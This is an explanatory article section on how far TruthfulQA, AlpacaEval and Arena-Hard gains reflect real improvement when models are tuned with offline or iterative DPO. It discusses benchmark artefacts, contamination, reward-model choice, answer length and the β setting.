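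### What does a gain on TruthfulQA mean?

The strangest result in that table comes from the code-only dataset, which raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points even though its pairs teach a model nothing about the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests. The same training lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%, so the model probably didn't become more truthful in any useful sense.

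One possible explanation is that TruthfulQA rewards a model for assigning lower probability to popular falsehoods. Lin and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse on it, apparently because they had learned common misconceptions better. Training that disrupts a model's predictions of what people usually write could therefore raise its score. This explanation is speculative, and the code data had almost no effect with Qwen.

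A model tuned towards a careful assistant's style might also favour the true answers just because of their wording. True answers in the test often sound cautious or deflating ("nothing happens"), while false ones make a striking claim.

When the test shows all the options at once, a model can also look for the odd one out, since the false options are often variations on one misconception. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a simple rule could score about 80% this way without seeing the question. The benchmark's team accepted the criticism and so now recommends the version with two options. It also found that models scored very similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that they weren't using the trick much and that older results are still roughly valid. This comparison is a fair defence against Turner's objection, but it doesn't address the others.

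The questions have been public since 2021, so they may be in any recent model's pretraining data, and UltraFeedback drew some of its prompts from them. The dataset comparison gives some reassurance here. If leaked questions were the main reason for higher scores, UltraFeedback should have produced an unusually large gain, but with Llama it came fourth of the five. (Some copies of UltraFeedback leave those questions out, so this isn't conclusive.)

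The multiple-choice format also doesn't measure hedging or abstention, so a model could stop expressing uncertainty and keep the same score. SimpleQA and claim-by-claim checks such as FActScore and VeriScore avoid part of this problem, but few studies comparing tuning methods use them.

### Reward, length and distance

The choice of reward model can account for all of iterative DPO's chat advantage on AlpacaEval. When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with the older UltraRM-13B and kept the rest of the online recipe, the win rate fell from 31.3% to 20.7%, below the offline model's 22.5%. On Arena-Hard, the UltraRM version still scored slightly higher than the offline model, with 24.3% against 22.4%. It scored 59.9% on TruthfulQA, close to the other models.

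Longer answers can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the test. With a penalty for long answers, one model scored 6.8 points higher on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, but 7.0 points lower on Arena-Hard, which didn't.

The contrast between the two answers in a training pair appears to matter more than how good the answers are. Pang and colleagues trained models on sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and got the best chat results from pairs with the widest difference in rating. They also compared training on 2,000 pairs of good answers with training on 2,000 pairs of bad ones, and the length-controlled win rates differed by less than a point. However, the two answers in each of those pairs had tied ratings, so DPO had little to learn from either set. Iterative DPO tends to produce wide differences because it trains on the best and worst of many answers, but an offline dataset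 can be built the same way.

Then there is the distance that training moves the model. Qu and colleagues ran offline DPO on the same Llama-3-8B model and data with several values of β, the strength of the pull towards the reference model:

| β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% |
| 0.01 | 19.2% |

The spread is 12.6 points, more than the 8.8-point gap between Dong and colleagues' offline and iterative models. A poorly chosen β for either model could create a gap of that size or hide one.

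The number of updates raises the same difficulty. Dong and colleagues' iterative run made two passes over each round's pairs, or roughly 940 updates, while the offline run made one pass over its data. Giving the offline run more passes may not be fair either, since Kim and colleagues' model got worse when trained repeatedly on fixed data. It is better to compare models at equal KL distance, as Tang and colleagues did. Online tuning still did better in their comparison, but they measured quality as judged by a preference model, not truthfulness, calibration or mathematics.
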